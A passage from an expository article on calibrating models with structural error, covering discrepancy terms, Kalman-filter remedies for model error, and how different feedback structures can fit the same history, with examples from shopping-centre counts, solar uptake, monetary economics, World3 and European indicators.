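| Kennedy–O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Bayesian version of L2 calibration | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong, without the remainder | 0.028 | 100% |
| Li and Xiong, full method | 0.011 | 100% |

The full method was clearly the most accurate, although this is one dataset, which the researchers had to alter for confidentiality. The orthogonal and L2 methods show the drawback of redefining the parameter. Both gave concentrated posteriors but were overconfident outside the data. The Kennedy–O'Hagan posterior was nearly flat, so it barely constrained the parameters, but its wide intervals contained almost all the outcomes.

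### Other sources of information about δ

Measuring several outputs at once can help to separate θ from δ. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) lists this among the standard remedies, along with observing the system under different operating conditions. At the shopping centre, the number of till receipts also depends on how many shoppers arrive, but staff who walk in to start work inflate only the door count. If the modeller knows how many receipts an average shopper generates, they can infer the arrival rate from the receipts and then the number of staff from the door count.

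The confounding returns if the receipts need their own discrepancy term, for instance because shoppers buy less on some days. Any arrival rate can then fit both outputs, with one δ for the door count and another for the receipts. A second output helps only to the extent that the modeller can rule out some combinations of errors.

Modellers can also learn about part of the discrepancy by experimenting on the model. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call this part internal discrepancy. It comes from simplifications that the modeller can vary, such as holding a parameter constant over time, treating different age groups alike or solving the equations on a coarse grid. The modeller runs the model many times with plausible changes to these choices and records how far the output shifts on average and how much it varies.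 Repeating this at different parameter values shows whether the discrepancy depends on them.

External discrepancy is the model error that such experiments cannot measure, including error from processes that nobody has thought of. Estimating it requires judgement. One approach is to imagine a better version of the model and estimate how its output would differ. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of Atlantic Ocean circulation that added a notional extra compartment to the model to represent missing flows.

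Suppose a modeller runs an internal experiment on the shopping-centre model, varying the share of people who leave each hour between 20% and 30%. Starting with 100 people, the forecast for the next hour ranges from 120 to 130, but if people dislike crowds, the real figure is 137.5. The modeller would have found an error this large only if they had thought to make the share depend on the crowd, or had tried a much wider range. Internal experiments therefore give only a lower limit on the uncertainty.

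### A regional groundwater model

Researchers who test on simulated data know the true parameters, but they also choose the error. *Quantifying model structural error* (2017) applied a discrepancy term to a model of a real regional aquifer. The model was too slow for the many runs that Bayesian calibration requires, so its researchers replaced it with fast machine-learning approximations. They then calibrated it twice, once classically and once with a statistical model of the structural error, estimated together with the parameters.

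The two calibrations gave substantially different parameter values. The one with an error term predicted the aquifer significantly more accurately and had reasonable uncertainty intervals, which is good evidence that a discrepancy term can improve predictions in practice. The evidence that it reduces parameter compensation is weaker. The researchers conclude that it does, and the change in the estimates is consistent with this, but nobody knows the aquifer's real parameter values. By the confounding argument, a different prior for the error could have produced different estimates without worsening the fit.

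### Does a flexible δ hide ignorance?

Critics object that a sufficiently flexible δ can make any model fit. A good fit is then no evidence of whether the equations are right, and the researcher may never look for the missing mechanism. The prior for δ also permanently affects the parameter estimates, and few people know enough to choose it well. Plumlee reports that one research group discarded the full Kennedy–O'Hagan posterior partly for this reason, and that even experienced statisticians who commented on the original paper found the prior difficult to choose.

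The usual reply is that omitting δ is also a choice of prior, and an extreme one, because it treats the discrepancy as certain to be zero under all conditions. For the simple machine, that assumption produced a narrow posterior around a wrong value. Goldstein and colleagues consider even a crude allowance, such as an extra 10% error on every prediction, far better than none.

The reply is convincing as an argument about uncertainty. A modeller who knows the equations are imperfect has no good reason to report a posterior that assumes otherwise. But a wide posterior does not explain anything, and the critics are right that δ is no substitute for finding the error. A reasonable compromise is to repeat the calibration with several defensible priors for δ and report how far the parameters move. In the calculation with two measurements, β ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 depending on the prior.

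The estimated δ can also help engineers find the missing mechanism. In the simple machine, changing β adds a straight line to δ but leaves its curvature the same. With enough data, an engineer can therefore see that each additional unit of effort produces less work than the one before, whatever the value of β, which is a reason to look for friction.

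## Allowing for model error inside a filter

A Kennedy–O'Hagan discrepancy term corrects a model's output but not its equations. In a model that evolves over time, an error in the dynamics carries over from one step to the next, unlike an error in the output. If the camera at the shopping centre always counts ten people too many, every reading is ten too high. If the model omits ten arrivals an hour, its predicted crowd is 10 people too small after one hour and 17.5 after two, and the gap eventually levels off at 40. In the growth example the gap never levels off, because the model enlarges any error by 24% at every step.

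Model error accumulates faster when it persists from step to step. *Accounting for model error due to unresolved scales within ensemble Kalman filtering* (Mitchell and Carrassi, 2014) shows that, over short periods, the variance of a persistent error grows with the square of time, while the variance of independent errors grows in proportion to time. Suppose a forecast of the door count has an hourly error with a standard deviation of 6. After nine hours the standard deviation is 18 if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, and 54 if the same error recurs every hour. Process noise in a standard filter is independent from step to step, so a modeller who matches it to one-hour errors may report a nine-hour uncertainty that is a third of what it should be if the real error persists.

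### Adding noise

The simplest remedy is to make the filter trust its model less, by enlarging the forecast variance P before each update. This is called covariance inflation, and it has two common forms:

additive: P → P + Q_extra

multiplicative: P → (1 + δ)P

In the first shopping-centre example, P was 100 and the gain was 0.8. With δ = 0.9, P becomes 190 and the gain rises to 0.88. Mitchell and Carrassi found that this value of δ worked best for a standard ensemble filter whose model lacked 360 of the true system's 396 variables.

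Scheffler, Ruiz and Pulido (2018) point out in *Inference of stochastic parameterizations for model error treatment* that multiplicative inflation assumes model error has the same pattern as the uncertainty already in the ensemble. If all the copies have the same value for a variable, multiplying their spread leaves it at zero. Additive inflation avoids this, but the modeller must choose the noise for every variable, which Harlim notes is difficult when the variables have different units.

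Both forms suit errors that average zero. We can test them on a systematic error with the earlier example of shoppers who dislike crowds. The model keeps α at 50 and β at 0.25, which give the right forecast when 200 people are inside. Real arrivals and departures vary with a variance of 64, as the model assumes, and we suppose the filter has the exact current crowd size. With 100 people inside, the forecast for the next hour is 12.5 too low, and the 95% intervals contain the outcome only 65% of the time. Raising Q from 64 to 171 restores 95% coverage at 100 people and gives at least 95% for any crowd between 100 and 240.

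Now the manager asks what would happen if a new bus stop doubled arrivals to 100 an hour. The model's crowd settles at 100/0.25 = 400 people, but the real crowd would settle at about 283. Inflation made the uncertainty ranges of the short forecasts realistic, but it doesn't correct this error. The extra noise widens the model's 95% range from 376–424 to 361–439, still centred on 400. The causal effect in the model is also unchanged, with each additional hourly arrival eventually adding four people to the crowd. The real effect is two people when the crowd is near 200.

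Even the variance can stay wrong. For a single variable, Harlim's general formula for the true forecast variance reduces to

P_true = P + Q_e + 2C

where Q_e is the variance of the model error and C is its covariance with the model's forecast. Inflation usually makes an allowance for Q_e and ignores C. In one of Harlim's examples, a slow variable interacts with a fast one that the model leaves out. Adding noise made the filter's estimates almost as accurate as those of a filter with the complete model, but the reported variance was still too small. The best one-variable model also needed a different decay rate, 2.2 instead of 2 when the fast variable is ten times faster. Part of the missing mechanism acts like a change in a parameter, so here some compensation is the right treatment.

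### Estimating a bias

If the error is roughly constant, the modeller can add it to the state vector and let the filter estimate it:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, θ) + b_{t−1} + w_t

b_t = b_{t−1}

A run of innovations with the same sign then changes b. This works well for a systematic error such as ten missing arrivals an hour, but it would work poorly for the crowd-averse shoppers, because the error in that case changes sign at 200 people.

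Mitchell and Carrassi estimate the bias from an archive instead. Weather centres keep records of past forecasts and of the corrected estimates that followed them. The average difference between the two gives b, and the covariance of the differences gives a matrix P_m. The filter then uses

forecast → forecast − c·b

P → (1 + δ)P + c²P_m

where c is a tuning factor. (Their version also removes doubtful correlations between distant places.) In a second version, they subtract a fresh random draw from the archive's error distribution at every step.

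They tested both methods on Lorenz-96, a ring of coupled equations used as a toy model of the atmosphere. In one run of 300 updates, the ordinary filter's error grew as large as the system's natural variability. The error settled at about 60% of that variability with the constant correction and about 25% with the random draws.

However, the archive did not capture the bias itself. A filter that assumes unbiased forecasts attributes part of every innovation to observation noise, so its past corrections understate the error. Suppose the shopping-centre model omits ten arrivals an hour. With a gain of 0.8, the updates add 9.4 people an hour on average. With a poor camera and a gain of 0.2, they add only 5, and the crowd estimate stays 20 people too low. The improvement in the Lorenz test therefore probably came more from the pattern of the random errors than from the bias correction.

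### Learning a correction that depends on the state

A more flexible correction is a function of the state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, θ) + δ(x_t) + w_t

*Estimating the Model Error in Dynamical Systems* (Wilkinson, Oakley and O'Hagan, 2010) sets out a way to learn δ from observations. Estimating δ requires the hidden states, and estimating the states requires δ, so the method alternates between the two. It starts by treating the error as white noise and uses a particle filter, followed by a backward pass through the data, to reconstruct likely histories of the state. It then compares each step of these histories with the model's prediction, fits a Gaussian process to the differences, puts the fitted process into the filter as δ, and repeats.

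In their toy example, the real system follows x_{t+1} = x_t − x_t² + u_t, where u_t is a random input, and the model is x_{t+1} = φx_t + u_t. The model's errors looked like white noise when they let it run without corrections, but showed a clear curve when they corrected the state after every step. A modeller who examines only uncorrected runs could easily conclude that a little extra process noise is enough to allow for the model error.

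A correction of this kind is more useful in a forecast than one that depends on time, because what the filter learns with 150 people inside on Monday also applies with 150 inside on Friday. For the crowd-averse shoppers, the right correction is 0.25x − x²/800. A filter that has learned it will also give the manager the right answer near 200 people, two extra people per additional arrival, so this method can repair a causal claim, which inflation cannot do.

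It can do so only within limits. If the data stop at 240 people, a Gaussian process will drift back towards zero correction before it reaches 283. The error must also depend on the variable in the function. If shoppers leave faster in the evening, and the centre happens to be fullest then, the filter may learn the same curve although crowding has no effect. And the parameter is no longer identifiable, just as with a static discrepancy. In the toy example the correction is

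δ(x) = (1 − φ)x − x²

so φ = 1 with a correction of −x² and φ = 0.8 with a correction of 0.2x − x² give identical forecasts. Wilkinson and colleagues had tried their method only on simple models, and they warn that systematic error may be hard to discover when the state has many more variables than the data.

Harlim compares two ways to fit a simple correction for model error. The true system had 8 slow and 256 fast variables, but the model contained only the slow ones. The correction consisted of a damping term, proportional to the state, and white noise. Fitting it in advance, by regression on the model's errors, produced filter estimates that were less accurate than the raw observations. When the filter estimated the damping and noise together as data arrived, its errors were close to those of a filter with all 264 variables. A more complex correction, with a cubic curve and correlated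 noise, made the filter diverge completely when fitted in advance.

### Making the parameters random

Noise can also enter through a parameter:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, θ + η_t)

where η_t is a new random draw at each step. In the shopping centre, noise in β with a standard deviation of 0.03 moves the next hour's crowd by about 3 people when 100 are inside and by 9 when 300 are. This suits an error that is unpredictable but grows with the state. Atmospheric modellers do something similar with stochastic parameterisations, which randomly perturb the terms that represent small-scale processes such as clouds.

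The modeller still has to know how large the noise should be, and state augmentation cannot estimate this. Copies of the model with large noise and copies with small noise give the same forecast on average. The covariance between the noise level and the forecast is therefore close to zero, and so is the gain. Scheffler and colleagues instead run many ensemble filters side by side, each with its own noise settings. An outer filter compares their average forecasts with the data over several updates and adjusts the settings. The method worked in their tests on Lorenz-96, though they intend it for tuning a system in advance, not for daily use.

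If η_t persists from one step to the next, it becomes the drifting parameter from earlier sections, and the size of its steps matters just as much. *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number* (Steyn and Parag, 2025) examines two programs that epidemiologists use to estimate the effective reproduction number, R_t. Both assume that the number of new cases follows a Poisson distribution with mean R_t·Λ_t, where Λ_t measures how infectious recent cases are today. EpiEstim treats R_t as constant over a trailing window, often a week. EpiFilter lets R_t follow a random walk whose steps have a standard deviation of η√R_t, with η set to 0.1 by default.

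In simulated epidemics, the default settings usually smoothed too much. EpiEstim's 95% intervals contained the true R_t 8.9% of the time when R_t rose and fell in a regular wave, and 74.4% of the time when it changed in sudden steps. Steyn and Parag then averaged over all window lengths from 1 to 30 days, weighting each by how well it had predicted the next day's cases. This raised coverage to 81.1% for the wave and 94.4% for the steps. The same approach raised EpiFilter's coverage in the wave simulation from 81.1% to 92.2%.

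More cases made EpiEstim's coverage worse. Suppose R_t climbs steadily from 0.9 to 1.1 during a week. The estimate will be about 1.0, the average for the week. With 10 cases a day, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.77 to 1.23, which includes the current value of 1.1. With 100 cases a day, it runs from 0.93 to 1.07, which excludes the current value. The assumption that R_t is constant during the window is false at either case count, and more cases only narrow the interval around the average.

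These settings could have affected decisions in Auckland in 2021. On 13 September the government announced that it would relax restrictions the following week because R_t was consistently below one. That day, the central estimates from both programs rose above one when averaged over smoothing settings. With default settings, EpiFilter's estimate did so 7 days later and EpiEstim's 17 days later. But all four versions first excluded values below one at nearly the same time, on 30 September or 1 October. The true R_t is unknown, so the earlier estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

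### Discounting surprising data

The methods so far change the model. Generalised Bayesian filters change the update instead, by giving surprising observations less weight. Reimann and Reich (2026), in *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification*, calculate

k² = 1 / (1 + z²/q²)

where z² is the normalised innovation squared and q² is a threshold, by default the number of measurements per step. The filter then proceeds as if the observation variance were R/(2k²), with a small shift in the observation itself. For a single measurement, an innovation of one standard deviation leaves R unchanged, one of three standard deviations multiplies it by five, and a perfect match halves it.

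This works well when occasional readings are faulty. In simulations of a moving target, Reimann and Reich replaced up to a quarter of the measurement errors with much larger ones. Across the levels of contamination, the median coverage of a standard Kalman filter's 90% intervals was 64%, compared with 86% for their filter and 92% for WoLF, an earlier filter of the same type. On a 40-variable Lorenz-96 system, the standard filter's median coverage was 12%, compared with 91% for theirs and 98% for WoLF.

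The method fails when the readings are right and the model is wrong. Suppose a model assumes that a cold store stays at a constant temperature. After 20 readings from a thermometer with an error variance of 1, the estimate is 0 °C with a variance of 0.05. The next reading is 5 °C. A Kalman filter moves the estimate to 0.24 °C and Reimann and Reich's filter moves it to 0.02 °C, which is better if the thermometer glitched. But if someone has left the door open and the store really is at 5 °C, Reimann and Reich's filter reaches only 0.11 °C after five readings of 5 °C. It treats each correct reading as another outlier because the estimate has hardly moved since the last one.

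Shen, Duran-Martin and Oates (2026), in *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering*, observed this in a Lorenz-96 test where the real system occasionally switched to different forcing. Two filters designed to resist outliers did worse than an ordinary extended Kalman filter, which approximates curved equations with straight lines. Reimann and Reich acknowledge the danger and consider methods that reject observations outright suitable only where reliable data are plentiful, so these methods would not suit most annual social statistics.

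### Predictively oriented filtering

Shen and colleagues propose a different update. They start from the fact that a Bayesian update can be written as a minimisation. The filter chooses the distribution q for the state that minimises a loss plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the forecast distribution. The two losses are

Bayes: −E_q[log p(y | x)]

predictively oriented: −log E_q[p(y | x)]

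The two losses apply the logarithm and the average in opposite orders. The Bayesian loss scores each candidate value of x separately and then averages the scores, so the best q concentrates on the highest-scoring value. The other loss averages the candidates' predictions before scoring the result, so a spread-out q can do better than a concentrated one.

In the earlier example, the model is normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, but the real variance is 4. The Bayesian posterior concentrates on the mean. In the predictively oriented version, a distribution q over θ with variance P predicts readings with variance 1 + P. When a long record is judged as a whole, the best match is 1 + P = 4, so P settles at 3 instead of shrinking to zero. If the real variance is 1, the best P is zero and q also concentrates.

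Shen and colleagues say that such a posterior concentrates if and only if the model is right. But if the real variance is 0.5, the best P is again zero even though the model is wrong, because spreading q can only add variance. The method can therefore correct overconfident predictions but not underconfident ones. It also changes what the spread of q means. After many readings we know the mean of the data very precisely, yet q still has a standard deviation of 1.7, which is suitable for predicting the next reading but a poor measure of how well we know θ.

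A filter has to work one observation at a time, and its spread need not settle at the same value. Shen and colleagues restrict q to normal distributions and solve for its mean and variance numerically. They prove that, from the same starting point, the mean moves no further than a Kalman filter's, and that with one state variable the variance is at least as large. The variance also depends on the data, unlike a Kalman filter's. Applied to the cold store, with every reading at 5 °C, the three updates give these estimates (standard deviations in parentheses):

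| Reading | Kalman | Reimann and Reich | Predictively oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 (0.22) | 0.02 (0.22) | 0.20 (0.45) |
| 2 | 0.45 (0.21) | 0.04 (0.22) | 0.63 (1.03) |
| 3 | 0.65 (0.21) | 0.06 (0.22) | 1.61 (1.65) |
| 4 | 0.83 (0.20) | 0.09 (0.22) | 3.02 (1.67) |
| 5 | 1.00 (0.20) | 0.11 (0.22) | 4.03 (1.29) |

The first unexpected reading barely moves the predictively oriented estimate but doubles its standard deviation. The wider spread then gives later readings more weight. A Kalman filter with a process noise variance of 1 would have reached 4 °C at the second reading, but the modeller would have had to expect such changes, and the estimate would have been noisier throughout. The new method is attractive because the modeller doesn't have to set a process noise variance.

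The experiments support this in a narrow range of conditions. Shen and colleagues tracked a simulated object in two dimensions, with 500 repetitions. WoLF was most accurate when the measurements contained outliers. The predictively oriented filter was better when the object's motion was more erratic than the model allowed, especially during sudden manoeuvres. It also did better in the Lorenz-96 test with switching forcing. It ran 10 to 20 times slower than a Kalman filter, and its theoretical properties are not yet well understood.

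These tests scored only the error in the estimated state, which reveals little about whether the filters' uncertainty was accurate. In *An Unscented PrO Kalman Filter* (October 2026), Kean, Shen and Oates filled part of this gap by also scoring the probability that each filter gave to the true state. They replaced the straight-line approximation in the forecast step with model runs from a set of points spread around the current estimate. On Lorenz-96 with its switching forcing, the predictively oriented filters beat their classical counterparts on both scores, under ordinary conditions and with more noise.

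With strongly curved dynamics, the choice of points greatly affected performance. The original filter's squared error was 3.3 times that of the best new variant, and its penalty for misjudged probabilities was 27 times as large. A variant with the standard textbook settings had the best probability score but 3.9 times the squared error, because it overestimated its uncertainty. Also using the technique in the update step took about seven times as long and gave no consistent improvement.

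All the tests in the second paper use one toy system and assume little process noise, which favours a filter that can widen its own uncertainty. Neither paper tests parameter estimation, although both note that parameters can be added to the state vector. A predictively oriented filter might report a suitably wide range for the shopping centre's arrival rate, but it would still forecast with the same function f, so its answer about the bus stop would be wrong for the same reason as before.

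### Agnostic disturbances in economics

Macroeconomists face the same choice about where to put the error. In their models, random disturbances to productivity, preferences or interest rates drive the economy, and theory determines which equations each disturbance enters. Den Haan and Drechsel (2021), in *Agnostic Structural Disturbances*, show that even a small mistake in this assignment can badly distort the parameter estimates and can give the economy's estimated response to a disturbance the wrong sign.

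Den Haan and Drechsel propose an "agnostic" disturbance that may enter every equation, with coefficients estimated from the data, whereas each of Inoue and colleagues' margins belongs to a particular part of the model. They applied the idea to the Smets–Wouters model, a standard description of the US economy. The data supported replacing two of the original disturbances, to the risk premium and to the productivity of investment, with agnostic ones. Judging by their estimated coefficients, the replacements resembled the originals in character but entered the model quite differently. The approach is more informative than plain noise because the coefficients can be interpreted, but it also adds many of them to estimate from the same data.

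### What the extra freedom costs

The price of a flexible correction is easiest to calculate for the door counter, where 50 shoppers and 6 staff arrive every hour. Let the model include both an arrival rate α and a constant bias b, so that it expects α + b people an hour. Before seeing any data, the modeller believes that α is about 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and that b is about zero. Unlimited data show that α + b is 56 and nothing more. The modeller's prior for b then determines how the filter divides the extra six people:

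| Prior standard deviation of b | Estimate of α | Standard deviation of α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 53.0 | 3.5 |
| 15 | 50.6 | 4.7 |

In the first row, the filter gives a wrong value with no uncertainty. In the last row, the uncertainty is realistic, but the standard deviation of α has fallen only from 5 to 4.7, so even an endless record provides almost no information about how many shoppers arrive. The estimate of 50.6 is close to the truth only because the modeller's first guess was close. With a first guess of 40, the same data would have given 41.6.

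## Different feedback structures that fit the same history

When the door-counter model contained both an arrival rate and a bias, the data determined only their sum. A modeller faces the same difficulty in explaining why something grows. Suppose the share of households with solar panels in a town starts at 2% and grows by 15% a year, to 2.3% and then 2.6%. At least three structures could produce this trend.

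One structure that can fit the same history is a feedback loop, in which a variable affects itself through a chain of effects. People see panels on their neighbours' roofs and buy their own, so panels installed this year lead to more next year. Another is an outside driver, which affects the variable but does not respond to it. For example, installers may advertise more every year because a parent company pays them to, regardless of how many panels they sell. The third is a common cause, which moves two variables that have no effect on each other. As panels get cheaper, households buy more of them and installers advertise more, even if the advertising does not increase sales.

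The difference matters when someone wants to change the trend. Stopping the advertising would end the growth in one case and have no effect in the other two. The same ambiguity arises in models of gradual disempowerment, where reliance on AI might reinforce itself or simply follow falling prices.

### One equation, many explanations

Let x be the share of households with panels and u the amount of advertising. A model that allows for both feedback and driving is

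x_{t+1} = (1 + f)x_t + b·u_t

Here f and b are coupling strengths, parameters that say how strongly one variable moves another. Suppose that advertising grows at a rate g and that x stays proportional to it, so x = k·u. Replacing u_t with x_t/k gives

x_{t+1} = (1 + f + b/k)x_t

Since x also grows at the rate g, it follows that

f + b/k = g

The history fixes only this sum. With g = 0.15, pure feedback (f = 0.15, b = 0), pure driving (f = 0, b/k = 0.15) and any mixture of the two all take x from 2% to 8.1% in ten years, through the same value every year. Even a negative f fits, which would mean that some households remove their panels each year and advertising more than makes up for it.

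The forecasts for the following ten years depend on what happens to the advertising:

| f | b/k | Advertising keeps growing | Advertising stays at its latest level | Advertising stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 32.7% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 0.075 | 0.075 | 32.7% | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| 0 | 0.15 | 32.7% | 20.2% | 8.1% |
| −0.10 | 0.25 | 32.7% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

Under pure driving, constant advertising adds the same number of new households every year, so x keeps rising in a straight line. x stays at 8.1% only if the advertising stops.

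### What a filter concludes

Suppose advertising causes all the growth, but the modeller leaves it out and fits x_{t+1} = (1 + f)x_t plus noise. The missing term, b·u_t, equals 0.15x_t, so f can compensate for it completely, and its estimate converges on 0.15 although the true value is zero. If the process noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.016 after five years, 0.007 after ten and 0.002 after twenty. By then the estimate is more than 80 standard deviations from the true value.

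Adding advertising to the model removes the false certainty, but the division of the total between f and b/k then depends on the prior, however long the record, as with the door counter. Suppose two analysts both centre their priors for f and b/k on zero. One thinks imitation is more likely to be strong and gives f a standard deviation of 0.10 and b/k one of 0.05. The other swaps the two standard deviations. From the same data, the first estimates that f is 0.12 and the second that it is 0.03, each with a standard deviation of 0.045. If advertising stopped, the first would expect about 25% of households to have panels ten years later and the second about 11%.

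Real series are never exactly proportional, and the irregularities contain some information. If an unusually sunny spring sells a few extra panels, feedback will multiply the surplus in later years, while an outside driver will not. But this evidence is weak. If advertising again causes all the growth and neither series contains measurement error, the standard error of f in a regression with both terms is roughly 0.3 after ten years and 0.14 after twenty, whatever the size of the random disturbances. That is too large to distinguish 0 from 0.15. The analyst can't wait for a much longer record either, because a share that starts at 2% and grows by 15% a year reaches 100% after 28 years.

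### What breaks the tie

A change in the driver's path can separate the explanations. If advertising stops growing after year ten, pure feedback and pure driving give the same forecast for year eleven, because that forecast depends on advertising in year ten. The two forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points in year twelve and by 2.1 in year fifteen. An analyst therefore needs a few years of data after the change, and confidence that nothing else changed at the same time.

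Differences between places can do the same job without the wait. Suppose advertising grows by 15% a year in one town, where x is 10 times u, and by 10% a year in another, where x is 20 times u. Then

f + b/10 = 0.15

f + b/20 = 0.10

The only solution is b = 1 and f = 0.05. This assumes that f and b are the same in both towns, which might be false if one is sunnier or richer. A second town with the same growth rate and ratio would add no information about f and b.

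Interventions are more reliable, but one may not be enough to identify the structure. If installers pay for their advertising out of sales and the advertising works, it is part of a feedback loop, although in the data it looks just like an outside driver. Two experiments at the end of year ten would tell four possible structures apart. In one, installers freeze their advertising at its current level. In the other, a charity gives panels to an extra 1% of households.

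| What produces the growth | Share with panels ten years after the freeze | Extra share ten years after the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours copy each other | 32.7% | 4.0 points |
| A parent company pays for advertising | 20.2% | 1.0 point |
| Sales pay for advertising, which leads to more sales | 20.2% | 4.0 points |
| Falling prices raise both sales and advertising | 32.7% | 1.0 point |

Finally, someone can measure one link directly. The history fixes the sum of b/k and f precisely, so a good measurement of one term also determines the other. If a trial that sends leaflets to randomly chosen streets shows that b/k is 0.05 ± 0.02, then f must be 0.10 ± 0.02.

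### Two theories of money

Macroeconomists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether a central bank could steady the economy by adjusting the money supply. Keynesians held that any change in the money supply affects output. Their opponents held that people anticipate predictable changes and adjust their prices, so only surprises affect output. Sargent (1976), in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, proved that data from an economy under a single policy rule cannot distinguish the two views.

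A small example shows why. Let y be the deviation of output from its trend and m the deviation of the money supply. Suppose the central bank tightens slightly when output was high:

m_t = −0.1y_{t−1} + s_t

where s_t is the part nobody could predict. The Keynesian model is

y_t = m_t + 0.9y_{t−1} + e_t

where e_t is a random shock. Replacing m_t with the bank's rule gives

y_t = s_t + 0.8y_{t−1} + e_t

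In this model, only surprises matter, and it has exactly the same errors in every period. The bank's rule ties money to past output, much as x = k·u ties panels to advertising.

Now suppose the bank reacts much more strongly, with −0.9 in place of −0.1. If the Keynesian equation still holds, the new rule cancels the effect of past output and reduces the variance of output by 64%, but if the surprise equation still holds, the rule has no effect on output. The same history is therefore consistent with a case for an active central bank or a passive one, depending on which equation still holds after the rule changes.

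In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent concludes that only differences in policy, over time or between countries, can provide evidence. He and Salih Neftci looked for such a difference in US data, in work later published as *A Little Bit of Evidence on the Natural Rate Hypothesis* (1978). They found that the rule for the money supply changed in 1965 and again, in an earlier dataset, after 1929. They then tested whether each equation had kept the same coefficients across the break:

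| Data | p-value, all changes in money matter | p-value, only surprises matter |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, post-war, break in 1965 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| Monthly, 1919–1940, break after 1929 | 0.008 | 0.076 |

A low p-value is evidence that the coefficients changed. The results favour the surprise model only modestly, since it barely passes at the usual 5% level both times. Both equations could also have changed. Sargent himself called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular".

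### When people respond to the change

Using a policy change to distinguish between two models assumes that at least one of them stays the same when policy changes. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that the standard economic models of the time did not stay the same. Their parameters summarised the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and therefore the parameters. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

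One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. In his simplified model, introducing the credit raises the amount of capital that firms want in proportion to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the annual cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. The other two terms describe expectations. If there is no credit this year, q is the probability of one next year, and if there is a credit, p is the probability that it continues. Lucas took r to be 0.14 and δ to be 0.15. For a credit that arrives unexpectedly and lasts forever, q is 0 and p is 1, and the expression equals 0.29. For a credit that appears for one year after an average gap of five, q is 0.2 and p is 0, and it equals 1.31.

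The temporary credit is therefore about 4.5 times as powerful, because firms rush to buy before it ends. Lucas expected a smaller ratio in a model with realistic delays. Even so, a modeller who had estimated the effect of permanent credits perfectly could misjudge the effect of a temporary one by a factor of several.

Lucas also explained why such models could forecast well. Forecasters routinely adjusted their equations after a run of errors in the same direction. He compared this to letting the model's parameters follow a random walk. When parameters drift this way, uncertainty about the economy's long-run behaviour is infinite, however well the model forecasts the next quarter. He concluded that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

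The Lucas critique makes it harder to find evidence that distinguishes between the feedback structures. If the driver in the solar example were a subsidy, announcing its end could cause a rush to buy, followed by a slump. A filter that assumed constant coupling strengths might produce a high estimate of feedback strength during the rush, because purchases would be rising while the subsidy was not. Lucas still thought that economists could forecast how people would respond to a policy rule if people understood the rule and economists modelled how people would adapt to it. He was much more pessimistic about forecasting responses to policies that follow no announced pattern.

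### Two routes to collapse in World3

World3 is a computer model of the world built for the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. It links population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Reinforcing loops make population and industry grow exponentially until limits in the other sectors stop this growth. Industry and population collapse because resources run out in the standard scenario, and because of pollution in a variant with twice the initial resources.

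*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) compared the 2005 version of the model with eight series of world data, most of them covering the past 50 years. The total error was 0.332 for the resource scenario and 0.347 for the pollution scenario, so the data hardly distinguish two different causes of collapse. Earlier comparisons had disagreed about which scenario fits best. Graham Turner's 2012 comparison favoured the resource scenario, while Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) favoured the pollution scenario and another in which technology postpones any collapse until near the end of the century.

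Nebel and colleagues then selected 35 parameters for possible adjustment. Their algorithm varied them one at a time, kept the value that reduced the total error most, and repeated the process. The error fell to 0.272, 18% lower than in the standard scenario. The recalibrated model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, and the cause is again resource depletion.

Some of the new values suggest parameter compensation. The fraction of people in the labour force rose from 0.75 to an impossible 1.02. The delay before persistent pollution takes effect rose from 20 to 116 years, so pollution peaked about 50 years later. The fit to industrial output and pollution improved greatly, but the error for human welfare doubled.

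The initial stock of resources has the most influence on which limit comes first, and its estimate depended on where the search began. The algorithm ended slightly below the standard value when it started there, but 30% above the standard value, with a slightly lower total error, when it started from twice that value. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed the best solution and that the origin of the collapse is "ambiguous". The data for resources and pollution are also the least accurate. Fossil fuel consumption is used as a proxy for all non-renewable resources, and carbon dioxide concentration for all pollution.

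All their recalibrations ended in overshoot and collapse, which they present as a sign of robustness. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on a particular parameter value. But every run used the same equations, and data from a growing economy contain little information about limits that have not yet taken effect. An earlier calibration, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted World3 to data from 1995 to 2012 and left overshoot out of its assessment for a similar reason, that accurate data on physical limits do not exist.

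### Inferring feedbacks from European data

World3's designers chose its feedback loops, but a newer approach is to look for the loops in data. *Exploratory Modelling of Multi-System Transformation Pathways from Real-World Data* (Roman, Soloviy and Kubeczko, 2026) applies this approach to ten yearly indicators for Europe from 2005 to 2025, including renewable energy, industrial emissions, green patents, environmental policy, green bonds and life satisfaction.

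Their method first rescales each indicator to run from 0 to 1 and estimates its rate of change in each year. It then builds a library of terms that might explain these changes, using the indicators and combinations of them. Finally, lasso regression selects a few terms for each equation. It minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes most coefficients exactly zero.

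The resulting equations reproduce the main trends. Roman and colleagues interpret them as a network in which green innovation and life satisfaction reinforce each other. In this network, emissions add to environmental stress, measured by pressure on water supplies, and this stress holds back renewable energy and resource productivity. Stricter policy encourages green finance, which supports innovation.

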